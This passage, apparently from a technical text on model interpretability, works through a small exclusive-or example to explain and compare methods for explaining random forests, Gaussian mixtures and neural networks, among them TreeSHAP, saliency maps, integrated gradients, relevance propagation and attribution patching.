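Permutation importance gives the two inputs equal scores but does not reveal their interaction. If the model outputs $+1$ for positive and $-1$ for negative, shuffling $x_1$ changes its value in half the cases on average, and each change flips the output, an error of 2. The mean squared error therefore rises from 0 to $\tfrac12\cdot 2^2=2$, and shuffling $x_2$ has the same effect. Shuffling either input also raises the error from 0 to 2 for the additive model $2x_2-2x_1$ on data that it fits perfectly, although this model has no interaction and the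 first consists entirely of one.

Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, distinguished capturing an interaction from detecting it. An importance score *captures* an interaction if it picks out an input that acts through one, and *detects* it if it identifies the interaction itself. In their simulations of gene-gene interactions, impurity importance captured the interactions in most scenarios, but strong individual effects of other genes could mask them.

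The scores can also mislead about single inputs. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, generated samples of 120 cases with one continuous input and four categorical inputs, which had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the inputs was related to the outcome, but impurity importance, averaged over 1,000 simulations, strongly favoured the continuous input and those with many categories. Impurity importance still failed to single out the two-category input when they made the outcome depend on it alone, with a 30 per cent chance of a positive outcome in one category and 70 per cent in the other.

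One cause is that an input with more categories can be split in more ways. Two categories allow one split, four allow seven and twenty allow 524,287, so an input with twenty categories has far more chances to separate the classes by luck. The other cause is that each tree is trained on cases drawn with replacement, which exaggerates chance associations.

Permutation importance had no such bias on average, but its scores varied more for inputs with many categories, so a useless input could come first in a single run. When the real effect was weak (45 against 55 per cent), the standard forest ranked the right input first in only about one run in five, no better than chance. Strobl and colleagues recommended combining a different way of choosing splits with drawing cases without replacement, which raised this to 37 per cent.

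Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, later offered a corrected impurity score that is almost as fast to compute as the original. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, addressed the separate problem of correlated inputs. They found that permutation importance favours these inputs too, and proposed conditional shuffling to correct this. These corrections adjust each input's score but don't describe how inputs interact.

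### The Shapley value and TreeSHAP

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides one prediction among the inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect on average if one knew only the inputs in the set $S$. Revealing the inputs one at a time moves the expectation from the average output to the actual prediction. The Shapley value of input $i$ is the change when $i$ is revealed, averaged over all orders in which one could reveal the $M$ inputs:

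$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output.

In the exclusive-or example at $(0,1)$, with all four points equally common, the expected output is 0 if at most one input is known and $+1$ if both are. Whichever input is revealed second gets credit for the whole change, so averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of one half. This is fairer than the 0 and 0.5 that impurity importance gave in the single tree, because it does not depend on which input the tree tests first.

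*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows how much the order of splits can distort impurity importance. In its first model, the risk of a disease is 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The second model adds 10 for every patient with a cough. Cough matters more in the second model, so the greedy algorithm now tests it before fever. But with equal numbers of patients in each of the four symptom groups, the reduction in mean squared error credited to cough falls from 800 to 625, while the Shapley value of cough for a patient with both symptoms rises from 30 to 35.

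Computing the formula directly is infeasible for larger models, because 100 inputs have about $10^{30}$ subsets. Lundberg and colleagues gave a faster exact method for trees, called TreeSHAP. For one set $S$ of known inputs, a tree's expected output is easy to find. The calculation starts at the top, follows the correct branch whenever the test concerns a known input, and otherwise follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training cases that took it. TreeSHAP does this for all subsets in a single descent. At each branch, it tracks the proportion of subsets that would reach that point, separately for each subset size because the weights in the formula depend on size. The algorithm can treat each tree separately, because the Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of their Shapley values.

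For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, this reduces the computation from the order of $TL2^M$ to $TLD^2$. Explaining an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth ten, with 100 inputs, took 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced the factor $D^2$ to $D$. Forests have an advantage here, because DeepSHAP, the corresponding method for deep networks described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is only an approximation.

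Exact Shapley values still depend on how the unknown inputs are handled. A second version of TreeSHAP replaces them with values from a reference data set, and according to the review, the two versions give different values whenever inputs are correlated. One number per input also doesn't reveal the interaction. At $(0,1)$, the additive model $x_2-x_1$, which has no interaction, also outputs 1 and gives each input a Shapley value of one half.

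To tell these models apart, one needs a number for each pair. Lundberg and colleagues define SHAP interaction values, which for two inputs rest on the difference

$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing).$$

At $(0,1)$ this equals 1 for exclusive-or and 0 for the additive model, so the interaction accounts for all of the exclusive-or prediction and none of the additive one. With 100 inputs, each prediction has 4,950 pairs to examine, and finding a pattern that involves three inputs jointly may require examining triples.

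### Replacing the forest with one tree

One can also try to rewrite a forest as a single tree. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) searched for the smallest tree that gives exactly the same answer as a forest on every possible input. Such a tree always exists, because the forest's thresholds divide the input space into a grid of cells and its answer is constant inside each cell. If every tree in an exclusive-or forest uses thresholds of exactly 0.5, there are four cells and the single tree has four leaves. But each additional input multiplies the number of cells. Seven thresholds on each of nine inputs produce $8^9$, or about 134 million cells.

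The method works on regions made up of cells. If the forest gives the same answer throughout a region, the region needs no further tests. Otherwise, for each possible split, the algorithm finds the smallest depth needed on each side and adds one to the larger of the two. The best split is the one with the lowest result. The algorithm stores each region's result to avoid solving it again, and skips splits that cannot improve the answer. Finding the smallest tree is still computationally hard in general, and the running time grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

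Vidal and colleagues applied this to forests of ten trees of depth three on six data sets. The table gives the average number of leaves over ten runs.

| Data set | Forest | Exact tree with least depth | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-Cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
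| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Pima-Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

The exact tree with the fewest leaves was smaller than the forest on three of the six data sets, but on the breast-cancer data it was more than fourteen times as large. Individual predictions did become easier to follow. The trees with the least depth had an average depth of 9.3, so a person has to check at most about nine tests, while the forest could require thirty.

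Much of the trees' size came from regions that contained no training cases, including impossible combinations such as a pregnant man. Pruning the splits that served only these regions reduced the average to 32.8 leaves, and accuracy hardly changed (0.803 against 0.804). But the pruned tree can disagree with the forest on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that matter when someone is checking a model for faults. These forests were also far smaller than one with 102,400 rules.

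If an approximation is acceptable, a few rules can predict nearly as well as a large ensemble of trees. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income from a large US survey. A single tree with four rules explained 28 per cent of the variation in new cases. An ensemble of 500 trees of depth six, each grown to correct the errors of the earlier ones, explained 55 per cent with 32,000 rules. Ten rules extracted from the ensemble, few enough to fit on a page, explained 50 per cent. On this data set, at least, they kept most of the ensemble's advantage over the single tree.

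But the short list is a different model, and it may reach similar answers in a different way. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared twelve ways of replacing a forest with something readable, on 67 data sets and 11 simulations, and found that none was best throughout. In simulations with additive effects, a linear model's predictions were close to the forest's, but the inputs it used did not match the forest's well. In two other simulations, the single tree picked as most typical of the forest matched the forest's use of inputs best and its predictions worst. In an exclusive-or simulation with eighteen irrelevant inputs, a weighted list of short rules agreed with the forest most often, though the same method did poorly when there were ten classes.

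A forest's parameters therefore don't need to be translated into input space, and users can list the rules behind a prediction and compute exact Shapley values for it. But forests of practical size are still hard to read as a whole, because a forest has no short exact description unless it is small or happens to be simple.

### What a mixture's parameters show

The mixture classifier for the exclusive-or example has one component centred on each of the four points. If the inputs are pixels, each centre is an image you can look at.

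A mixture also assigns each input a share of membership in every component,

$$r_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}.$$

Suppose the four components are equally common and have a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction. The input $(0.2,0.9)$ then has a 99.0 per cent probability of coming from the component at $(0,1)$, 0.8 per cent from the one at $(1,1)$ and 0.2 per cent from the one at $(0,0)$. A user can read this as "almost certainly a case of the first kind". The user can also generate new examples by picking a component with probability equal to its share $\pi_k$ and drawing a point from its bell curve. Comparing those examples with real data shows what the model gets wrong.

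Richardson and Weiss (2018), in *On GANs and GMMs*, tested how far this readability extends to whole images. They fitted a mixture of 1,000 components to 64-by-64-pixel colour photographs of faces and displayed some of its parameters. Each component has a mean face and ten directions in which faces near it vary. Adding a direction to the mean face, or subtracting it, produces another realistic face, with different glasses, facial hair or lighting, for example.

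One test compared a Gaussian mixture with generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading neural image generators of the time. The test sorted the training photographs into 100 groups of similar images, drew 20,000 new images from each model, and counted the groups whose share of the new images differed significantly from their share of the training photographs. The mixture got 21 groups wrong, the best GAN got 42 wrong, and the other GANs got between 68 and 94 wrong. For real photographs that the models had not seen, the count was 12.

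The mixture could also pick out unusual photographs by their low probability and fill in missing parts of a face with a direct formula. But its images were clearly blurrier, and using twenty times as many components sharpened them only by overfitting the training data. Image generators have changed so much since 2018 that the comparison is mostly of historical interest, but it shows that a mixture can represent complicated images with parameters that people can inspect one by one.

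It is hard to look at all the parameters of a Gaussian mixture when the data are images. The standard handwritten-digit images have 784 pixels, so a full covariance matrix has $784\cdot785/2=307,720$ distinct entries. With the centre, each component has 308,504 parameters, and ten components have about 3.1 million. A neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, enough to classify the ten digits, has 79,510 parameters.

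Richardson and Weiss avoided full covariance matrices, which would have required about 75 million entries per component for the faces. For each component, they stored only the mean, the ten directions and a noise level for each pixel. By their formula, the face model still had about 147 million parameters. They showed two of its 1,000 components in the paper, and inspecting the rest would mean going through 998 mean faces and 9,980 directions.

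The components also may not match real groups. Richardson and Weiss used 256 components for handwritten digits, and different styles of the same digit ended up in different components. That division is easy to understand, but a mixture can also cover one long, curved cluster with several bell curves, or two overlapping groups with a single bell curve. The division can also depend on where the fitting procedure started, so a component that a user names may be an artifact of the fit.

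### From components to a decision

A mixture classifier with equally common classes answers "positive" when

$$\frac{\sum_k \pi_k^{+}\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k^{+},\Sigma_k^{+})}{\sum_k \pi_k^{-}\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k^{-},\Sigma_k^{-})}>1,$$

where the plus and minus signs mark the two classes. In high dimensions, one component often dominates each sum, and the decision comes down to a comparison of two. Otherwise, every component contributes to the ratio, and looking at them separately does not reveal how an input affects it.

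In the exclusive-or example, the mixture's decision has the same form as the SVM's. If all four components have a variance of one half in every direction, the difference between the two class densities is exactly proportional to the output of the Gaussian-kernel SVM on the same four points. The effect of $x_1$ therefore changes sign with $x_2$ in both models. The mixture's centres are still easier to interpret than the SVM's stored points, because each centre describes a typical case, whereas an SVM tends to store borderline ones.

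Even the simplest mixture classifier can mislead someone who looks only at the centres. With one component per class and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for both, the logarithm of the ratio is linear in the inputs, with weights

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}).$$

In Haufe and colleagues' example of two channels with correlated noise, the class centres differ only in the first channel, yet the classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The centres correctly show where the classes differ, but understanding how the model decides also requires the covariance matrix, which contains nearly all of the 3.1 million parameters. A Gaussian mixture can therefore be a readable description of the data but, with many inputs, an opaque classifier.

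## What can backpropagation ask a trained network?

A neural network's parameters contain no stored cases, readable tests or typical examples to look up, so people who want to explain a network usually probe it, mainly with backpropagation. In a *gradient query*, they hold the trained parameters fixed and compute how some number in the network, such as the score for "cat", would change with each input. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) note in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that the backward pass used in training can also compute this gradient.

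### A backward pass on the exclusive-or network

A version of the exclusive-or network with rounder numbers makes the steps easy to follow:

$$z_1=x_1+x_2,\quad z_2=x_1+x_2-1,\quad h_1=\max(0,z_1),\quad h_2=\max(0,z_2),\quad f=h_1-2h_2.$$

Its output is 1 at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ and 0 at the other two points, so an output above one half means "positive".

The forward pass computes these quantities in order and stores them. The backward pass then computes, for each quantity $v$, the rate $\bar v=\partial f/\partial v$ at which the output changes with $v$. It starts from $\bar f=1$ and applies the chain rule,

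$$\bar v_j=\sum_i \bar v_i\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial v_j},$$

where the sum runs over the quantities $v_i$ that use $v_j$ directly. A rectifier has slope 1 when its input is above zero and slope 0 when it is below, so it either passes a rate back unchanged or blocks it.

| Quantity | At $(0.2,\,0.6)$ | At $(0.9,\,0.7)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1,\ z_2$ | 0.8, −0.2 | 1.6, 0.6 |
| $h_1,\ h_2$ | 0.8, 0 | 1.6, 0.6 |
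| $f$ | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| $\bar h_1,\ \bar h_2$ | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| $\bar z_1,\ \bar z_2$ | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |
| $\bar x_1,\ \bar x_2$ | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

At the first point, a small increase in either input raises the output. At the second, the same increase lowers it, because $h_2$ is now active and reduces the output twice as much as $h_1$ raises it.

Backpropagation can also show how the inputs affect a hidden unit if the backward pass starts at that unit. For $h_2$, the gradient is $(1,1)$ at $(0.9,0.7)$ and $(0,0)$ at $(0.2,0.6)$, where the unit is off. The zero gradient means only that no *small* change to the inputs affects the unit; raising $x_1$ by 0.3 would switch it on.

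Three of the four original points lie exactly on a kink, where a rectifier's input is zero and its slope is undefined, so the table uses two other inputs. Software has to pick a slope at a kink. At $(0,1)$, a slope of 0 for $h_2$ gives the gradient $(1,1)$ and a slope of 1 gives $(-1,-1)$. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, shows that careless choices can even produce a nonsensical answer. The function $|t|-|t|$ is zero everywhere, but with slope 1 for the first term at $t=0$ and slope −1 for the second, the chain rule gives a derivative of 2. In the 1980s Nesterov worked out a consistent way to choose these slopes, though standard software does not necessarily follow it. Real inputs seldom fall exactly on a kink, but many fall near one, where a tiny change of input can reverse the gradient.

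### Why the whole gradient is cheap

In a network with $L$ layers of rectifiers and output weights $v$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla f(x)=W_1^{\top}D_1\,W_2^{\top}D_2\cdots W_L^{\top}D_L\,v,$$

where $W_\ell$ is the weight matrix of layer $\ell$ and $D_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Backpropagation evaluates this product from the right. It begins with the vector $v$ and multiplies it by one matrix after another, so it never has to multiply two full matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 units takes 500,000 multiplications in the forward pass and about as many in the backward pass.

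The saving extends far beyond neural networks. Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, considered any function that a program computes by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They proved that computing the function and all its partial derivatives together takes at most four times as many operations as computing the function alone, however many inputs it has. If one counts only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant, the factor is three. Griewank (1989), in *On Automatic Differentiation*, gave a factor of at most five for computing a gradient, and later named the result the Cheap Gradient Principle. Estimates of the usual factor vary with what one counts as an operation. Baydin and colleagues give two to three, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five.

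The derivative of a product of $n$ numbers with respect to each number is the product of the others. Computing these $n$ products separately takes on the order of $n^2$ multiplications. The backward pass saves computation by reusing partial products, so the number of multiplications is only proportional to $n$.

The obvious alternative to backpropagation is to change one input at a time and rerun the model, which takes $n+1$ runs for $n$ inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so its gradient would take 150,529 forward passes instead of one forward and one backward. Baydin and colleagues timed both approaches on a formula from thermodynamics. With 50 inputs, computing the gradient took 28.6 times as long as evaluating the formula when they changed inputs one by one, and 1.96 times as long when they used a backward pass. Changing inputs one by one is also inexact,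 since a large step doesn't measure the local slope accurately and a very small one causes large rounding errors.

Larger changes to the input give information that a gradient lacks. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. In the exclusive-or network at $(0.9,0.7)$, setting $x_1$ to zero raises the output from 0.4 to 0.7. Extrapolating from the gradient would predict 1.3, which is too high because the slope changes sign between $x_1=0.9$ and $x_1=0$.

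Backpropagation computes gradients efficiently, but it has some limits. The backward pass needs the stored results of the forward pass, and Gasnikov and colleagues describe this memory as the bottleneck in training large networks. It also needs the program itself, so a customer who can only send inputs to a company's model over the internet cannot run a gradient query. Each backward pass gives the gradient of only one number. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, stresses that there is no "Cheap Jacobian Principle", meaning no comparable shortcut for the derivatives of many outputs at once. Getting a separate gradient for each of a classifier's 1,000 classes generally takes 1,000 backward passes.

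Interactions between inputs are even harder to obtain. For a smooth function, the second derivatives describe how the effect of one input depends on another, but computing all of them takes on the order of $n$ times as much computation as evaluating the function. For a network of rectifiers, they would also be useless. The exclusive-or network consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, even though the model depends entirely on an interaction. The interaction appears only when one compares gradients from different pieces, such as $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ in the table.

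### Saliency maps

The simplest gradient query displays the gradient of a class score as a picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, looked for a substitute for the weights of a linear model. Close to a particular image $I_0$, a linear function approximates the network's score $S_c$ for class $c$:

$$S_c(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

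The saliency map shows the absolute value of each entry of $w$. Each pixel of a colour image has three entries, for red, green and blue, and the map uses the largest of the three absolute values. One backward pass is enough to make a map, though Simonyan and colleagues averaged maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

They applied this to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The training labels named the object in each photograph but did not give its location. To test whether the maps showed the location, they entered a 2013 contest in which programs had to name an object and draw a box around it. They treated the brightest 5 per cent of pixels in each map as samples of the object and the darkest 30 per cent as samples of the background. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture to the colours of each group and used the two mixtures to outline the whole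 object. The method had an error rate of 46.4 per cent. The winning program, whose training included object locations, had an error rate of 29.9 per cent, but their own entry from the year before had also used locations and had an error rate of 50.0 per cent.

This is fairly good evidence that large gradients tend to fall on the object. It doesn't show that a map captures everything the network used, and the result depended partly on the colour matching. Simonyan and colleagues added that step because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

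A saliency map also discards the gradient's sign. In the exclusive-or network, the maps at $(0.2,0.6)$ and $(0.9,0.7)$ are identical, with a 1 for each input, although raising an input has opposite effects at the two points. A user can tell from a bright pixel that the score is sensitive to it, but not whether it counts for or against the class.

### Images that maximise a unit

A saliency map concerns one image. To find out what raises a score or a hidden unit's activity in general, one can search for an input that maximizes it. Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent did this in a 2009 technical report, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They started from a random image, computed the gradient of a hidden unit's activity with respect to the pixels, changed the image slightly in that direction, and repeated. They limited the image's total brightness, since otherwise the activity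 could grow simply because the pixel values did. Their networks had learned from handwritten digits and small patches of natural photographs without labels, so the training data didn't specify what the hidden units should represent.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the class scores of their photograph classifier, with a penalty on large pixel values in place of the bound:

$$\max_I\; S_c(I)-\lambda\lVert I\rVert^2.$$

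They maximised the raw score for the class rather than its probability, because a network can also raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of all the others. Maximising the probability gave less clear pictures. The pictures made from the raw score showed recognisable features of the class, but a single picture mixed several views of the object and did not look like a photograph.

On the exclusive-or network, the search ends on the line $x_1+x_2=1$, at a point that depends on the start. It moves up from $(0.2,0.6)$ to $(0.3,0.7)$ and down from $(0.9,0.7)$ to $(0.6,0.4)$. With a penalty ($\lambda$ below 1), the best point is $(0.5,0.5)$, the same compromise that the pre-image methods found for the kernel SVM. This point has the highest possible output but lies halfway between the two positive examples and resembles neither. The start matters even more for the hidden unit $h_2$. The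 gradient is zero at $(0.2,0.6)$, so the search never moves, while from $(0.9,0.7)$ the activity grows without limit unless the search is constrained.

Most later work was on how to restrain the search. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explain that an unrestrained search on an image network tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that strongly activate a unit but mean nothing to a person. They shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that still activated the unit after these changes could build up, and they searched over the image's frequencies instead of its pixels. In GoogLeNet, their search produced edges for units in the first layers, then textures and patterns, and parts of objects or whole objects in later layers.

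One picture per unit can mislead, so they also searched for several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them. For one unit, the results included both animal faces and car bodies, and a user who saw only one of those pictures would have given the unit the wrong name. The restraints also favour images that look natural to people, so it is hard to tell how much of the pictures' clarity comes from the restraints and how much from the network.

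### Recovering an input from a layer's code

The activities of all the units in a layer form a code for the input. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2015), asked how much of an image one can recover from such a code. If $\Phi(x_0)$ is the code of an original image $x_0$, they looked for an image $x$ with nearly the same code:

$$\min_x\;\frac{\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\rVert^2}{\lVert\Phi(x_0)\rVert^2}+R(x).$$

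The term $R(x)$ penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The search starts from noise and uses backpropagation to find how to change $x$ so that the codes move closer together.

This is the pre-image problem again, but in an easier form, because the code of a real image has at least one pre-image, the image itself. But many other images may share that code. When the search returns one of them, its differences from the original show what the layer has discarded.

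In the exclusive-or network, the input $(0.2,0.6)$ has the code $(0.8,0)$. A search that starts at $(0.1,0.1)$ ends at $(0.4,0.4)$, which has the same code. The hidden layer keeps the sum of the two numbers but not their difference, so the network's output cannot depend on which number was larger. This holds for every input, whereas a gradient describes the network only near one input.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the early layers of a photograph classifier kept almost everything in the image, so the recovered images were close to the originals. Images recovered from later layers were blurrier and more jumbled. Those from the last layers still contained recognisable parts of the object, but the position and size of these parts varied with the starting point of the search. This suggests that the later layers record which parts are present more reliably than where they are. However, some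 of the images' natural look comes from the penalty $R(x)$, and a detail missing from a recovered image may still be in the code if the search failed to find it.

### Dividing the output among the inputs

People who receive a prediction often want to know how much each input contributed to it. A natural first attempt is to multiply each input by its gradient, but the results may not add up to the output. At $(0.9,0.7)$ they are −0.9 and −0.7, which add up to −1.6, while the output is 0.4.

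Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), solved this by using gradients from many points. Their method, *integrated gradients*, needs a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t\,(x-x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

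The contributions always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, and Shapley values have a similar property. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral well.

The line from the baseline $(0,0)$ to $(0.9,0.7)$ crosses the kink at $x_1+x_2=1$ after 62.5 per cent of its length. The gradient is $(1,1)$ before the kink and $(-1,-1)$ after it, so the average gradient along the line is $0.625-0.375=0.25$ for each input. The contributions are $0.9\cdot0.25=0.225$ and $0.7\cdot0.25=0.175$, which add up to the output, 0.4.

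Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to photographs, retinal scans and text, among other data. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, phrases that indicate the type, such as "how many", made the largest contributions. The user chooses the baseline, though, and that choice affects the contributions. The exclusive-or network also outputs 0 at $(1,1)$, but with that point as the baseline, the contributions at $(0.9,0.7)$ become 0.1 and 0.3, so $x_2$ is now the more important input.

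*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs no baseline. It starts with the output and divides it among the units of the last layer in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and continues until it reaches the inputs. In its basic form, a unit $j$ with activity $a_j$ receives

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j\,w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k,$$

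where $w_{jk}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $k$, $R_k$ is the share that $k$ received, and $z_k$ is the weighted sum that enters $k$, including its constant.

At $(0.9,0.7)$, the output of 0.4 is the sum of 1.6 from $h_1$ and −1.2 from $h_2$. The 1.6 splits into 0.9 for $x_1$ and 0.7 for $x_2$. The −1.2 splits in the proportions $0.9:0.7:-1$, where −1 is the constant in $z_2$, giving −1.8 for $x_1$, −1.4 for $x_2$ and +2 for the constant.

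| Method at $(0.9,0.7)$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ | 0.225 | 0.175 | – | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients from $(1,1)$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | – | 0.4 |
| Basic relevance propagation | −0.9 | −0.7 | 2 | 0.4 |

The basic rule has simply reproduced the input times the gradient and assigned the remainder to a constant, which a picture of the inputs does not show. The same happens in rectifier networks in general, which is one reason Bach and colleagues and their successors developed other versions. Some treat positive and negative contributions separately. Others add a small number to $z_k$, because dividing by a sum close to zero can produce enormous shares. Bach and colleagues used the method to draw heat maps for handwritten digits and photographs, with different colours for evidence in favour of a class and against it.

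All three rows of the table account exactly for the same output of the same nine-parameter network, but they differ on which input matters more and even on whether the inputs count for or against that output. The arithmetic is correct in all three. When inputs interact, there is no single answer to how much each one contributed, so each method uses a convention that the user has to know to interpret the result.

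### Altering the backward pass

Gradients of image networks often look like noise. In *Tapping into the Black Box*, Satkiewicz (2025) attributes much of this noise to rectifiers that are barely on or barely off, and changes the backward pass to reduce it.

His argument starts from the fact that a rectifier network is linear for any fixed set of active units. At $(0.2,0.6)$, the exclusive-or network computes $x_1+x_2$, and at $(0.9,0.7)$ it computes $2-x_1-x_2$. A large network has a vast number of such linear pieces, each with its own weight vector, and the gradient at an input is the weight vector of the piece that contains it. Neighbouring pieces can have very different weight vectors because a unit's full contribution to the weight vector appears or disappears the moment the unit switches on or off.

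Satkiewicz leaves the forward pass alone, so that the network's predictions stay the same. In the backward pass, he replaces each rectifier's slope of 0 or 1 with a smooth function of its input,

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/0.3}},$$

which is near 0 for strongly negative $z$, one half at zero, and near 1 for strongly positive $z$. He calls the result an *excitation pullback*.

On the exclusive-or network, the true gradient jumps from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$ at $x_1+x_2=1$. The pullback is about $(0.26,0.26)$ at $(0.2,0.6)$ and $(-0.77,-0.77)$ at $(0.9,0.7)$, and it passes smoothly through zero when $x_1+x_2$ is about 0.98. This gives some warning that the network's behaviour is about to change, but the pullback doesn't give the correct rate of change, which is 1 for each input at $(0.2,0.6)$.

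He tested the method on three standard photograph classifiers. He changed a photograph in ten steps to raise the score for a chosen class, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Hardly any features were recognisable in the changes made with ordinary gradients, but features of the chosen class were recognisable in those made with pullbacks. The same smooth function worked for all three networks. It was harder to get equally good pictures from a more recently trained version of one of them.

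Satkiewicz goes much further. He proposes that the pattern of strongly active units for each input settles early in training, and that the network then behaves approximately like a kernel machine with a fixed feature space. The pullback would then approximate that machine's decision boundary, translated back into input space. If he is right, a trained network is much closer to an SVM than people usually assume. But his evidence is pictures from finished networks. He did not follow the units through training, and a backward pass could produce attractive pictures for other reasons.

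*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025), a later version of the work, gives a more modest justification. It interprets the smooth slopes as an average over nearby inputs, some of which would switch a given unit on and some off. It also adds measurements, replacing gradients with pullbacks in four explanation methods and scoring the results on 1,000 photographs for three networks. Pullbacks did better in 46 of 60 comparisons and worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. On a network called ResNet50, replacing plain gradients with pullbacks reduced the explanation's score for sensitivity to small image changes from 0.95 to 0.12. The gains were less consistent for a transformer, a type of network that uses a mechanism called attention to determine which parts of its input to combine.

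Their most striking pictures come from changing photographs in repeated steps towards a class, which can add the neck, eyes and beak of an ostrich to photographs that contain no ostrich. This version did worse than ordinary gradients on a check of whether explanations differ between classes, possibly because classes share features. The pictures are good evidence that standard networks contain recognisable patterns for a class. They are weaker evidence of why a network classified the original photograph as it did, since nothing in it looked like an ostrich.

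### Gradient queries on language models

A language model takes text as input, and words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. The model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a gradient query applies to those numbers. To get one score per token, one can take the length of its gradient, or multiply the gradient and the embedding element by element and add up the products. The pre-image problem also arises here in another form, because moving an embedding slightly in the direction of the gradient usually produces one that doesn't correspond to any token.

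A language model scores every possible next token, so a user also has to choose one score, or the difference between two, before running the backward pass. It takes one pass to explain why a model continued a sentence with "Paris" rather than "London", so explaining a page of text takes at least one pass per token.

Researchers now apply gradients to the internal activities of language models at least as much as to their inputs. Suppose two prompts lead to different answers, and a researcher wants to know which components of the model are responsible. The direct test is to copy one component's activity from the first prompt into a run on the second and check whether the answer changes, so testing thousands of components takes thousands of runs. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together with two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference in each component's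 activity between the two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to that activity.

The estimate assumes that the model is roughly linear between the two activities. The same assumption led to a prediction of 1.3 instead of 0.7 for the exclusive-or network. In *RelP* (2025), Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues compared the estimates with direct tests on GPT-2 Large, an older language model. For one type of component, the correlation was 0.006. It rose to 0.956 when they replaced the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which took a similar amount of computation.

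Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) also altered the backward pass, but first it replaced some of the model's layers with a trained substitute whose units are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, it then held the model's attention pattern and certain scaling factors fixed, so that each unit's direct influence on later units became linear. A backward pass then gives these influences exactly, and they can be drawn as a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. The diagram doesn't show how the model computed its attention pattern, and it describes the substitute, which only approximates the original model.

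## How far can the answers from backpropagation be trusted?

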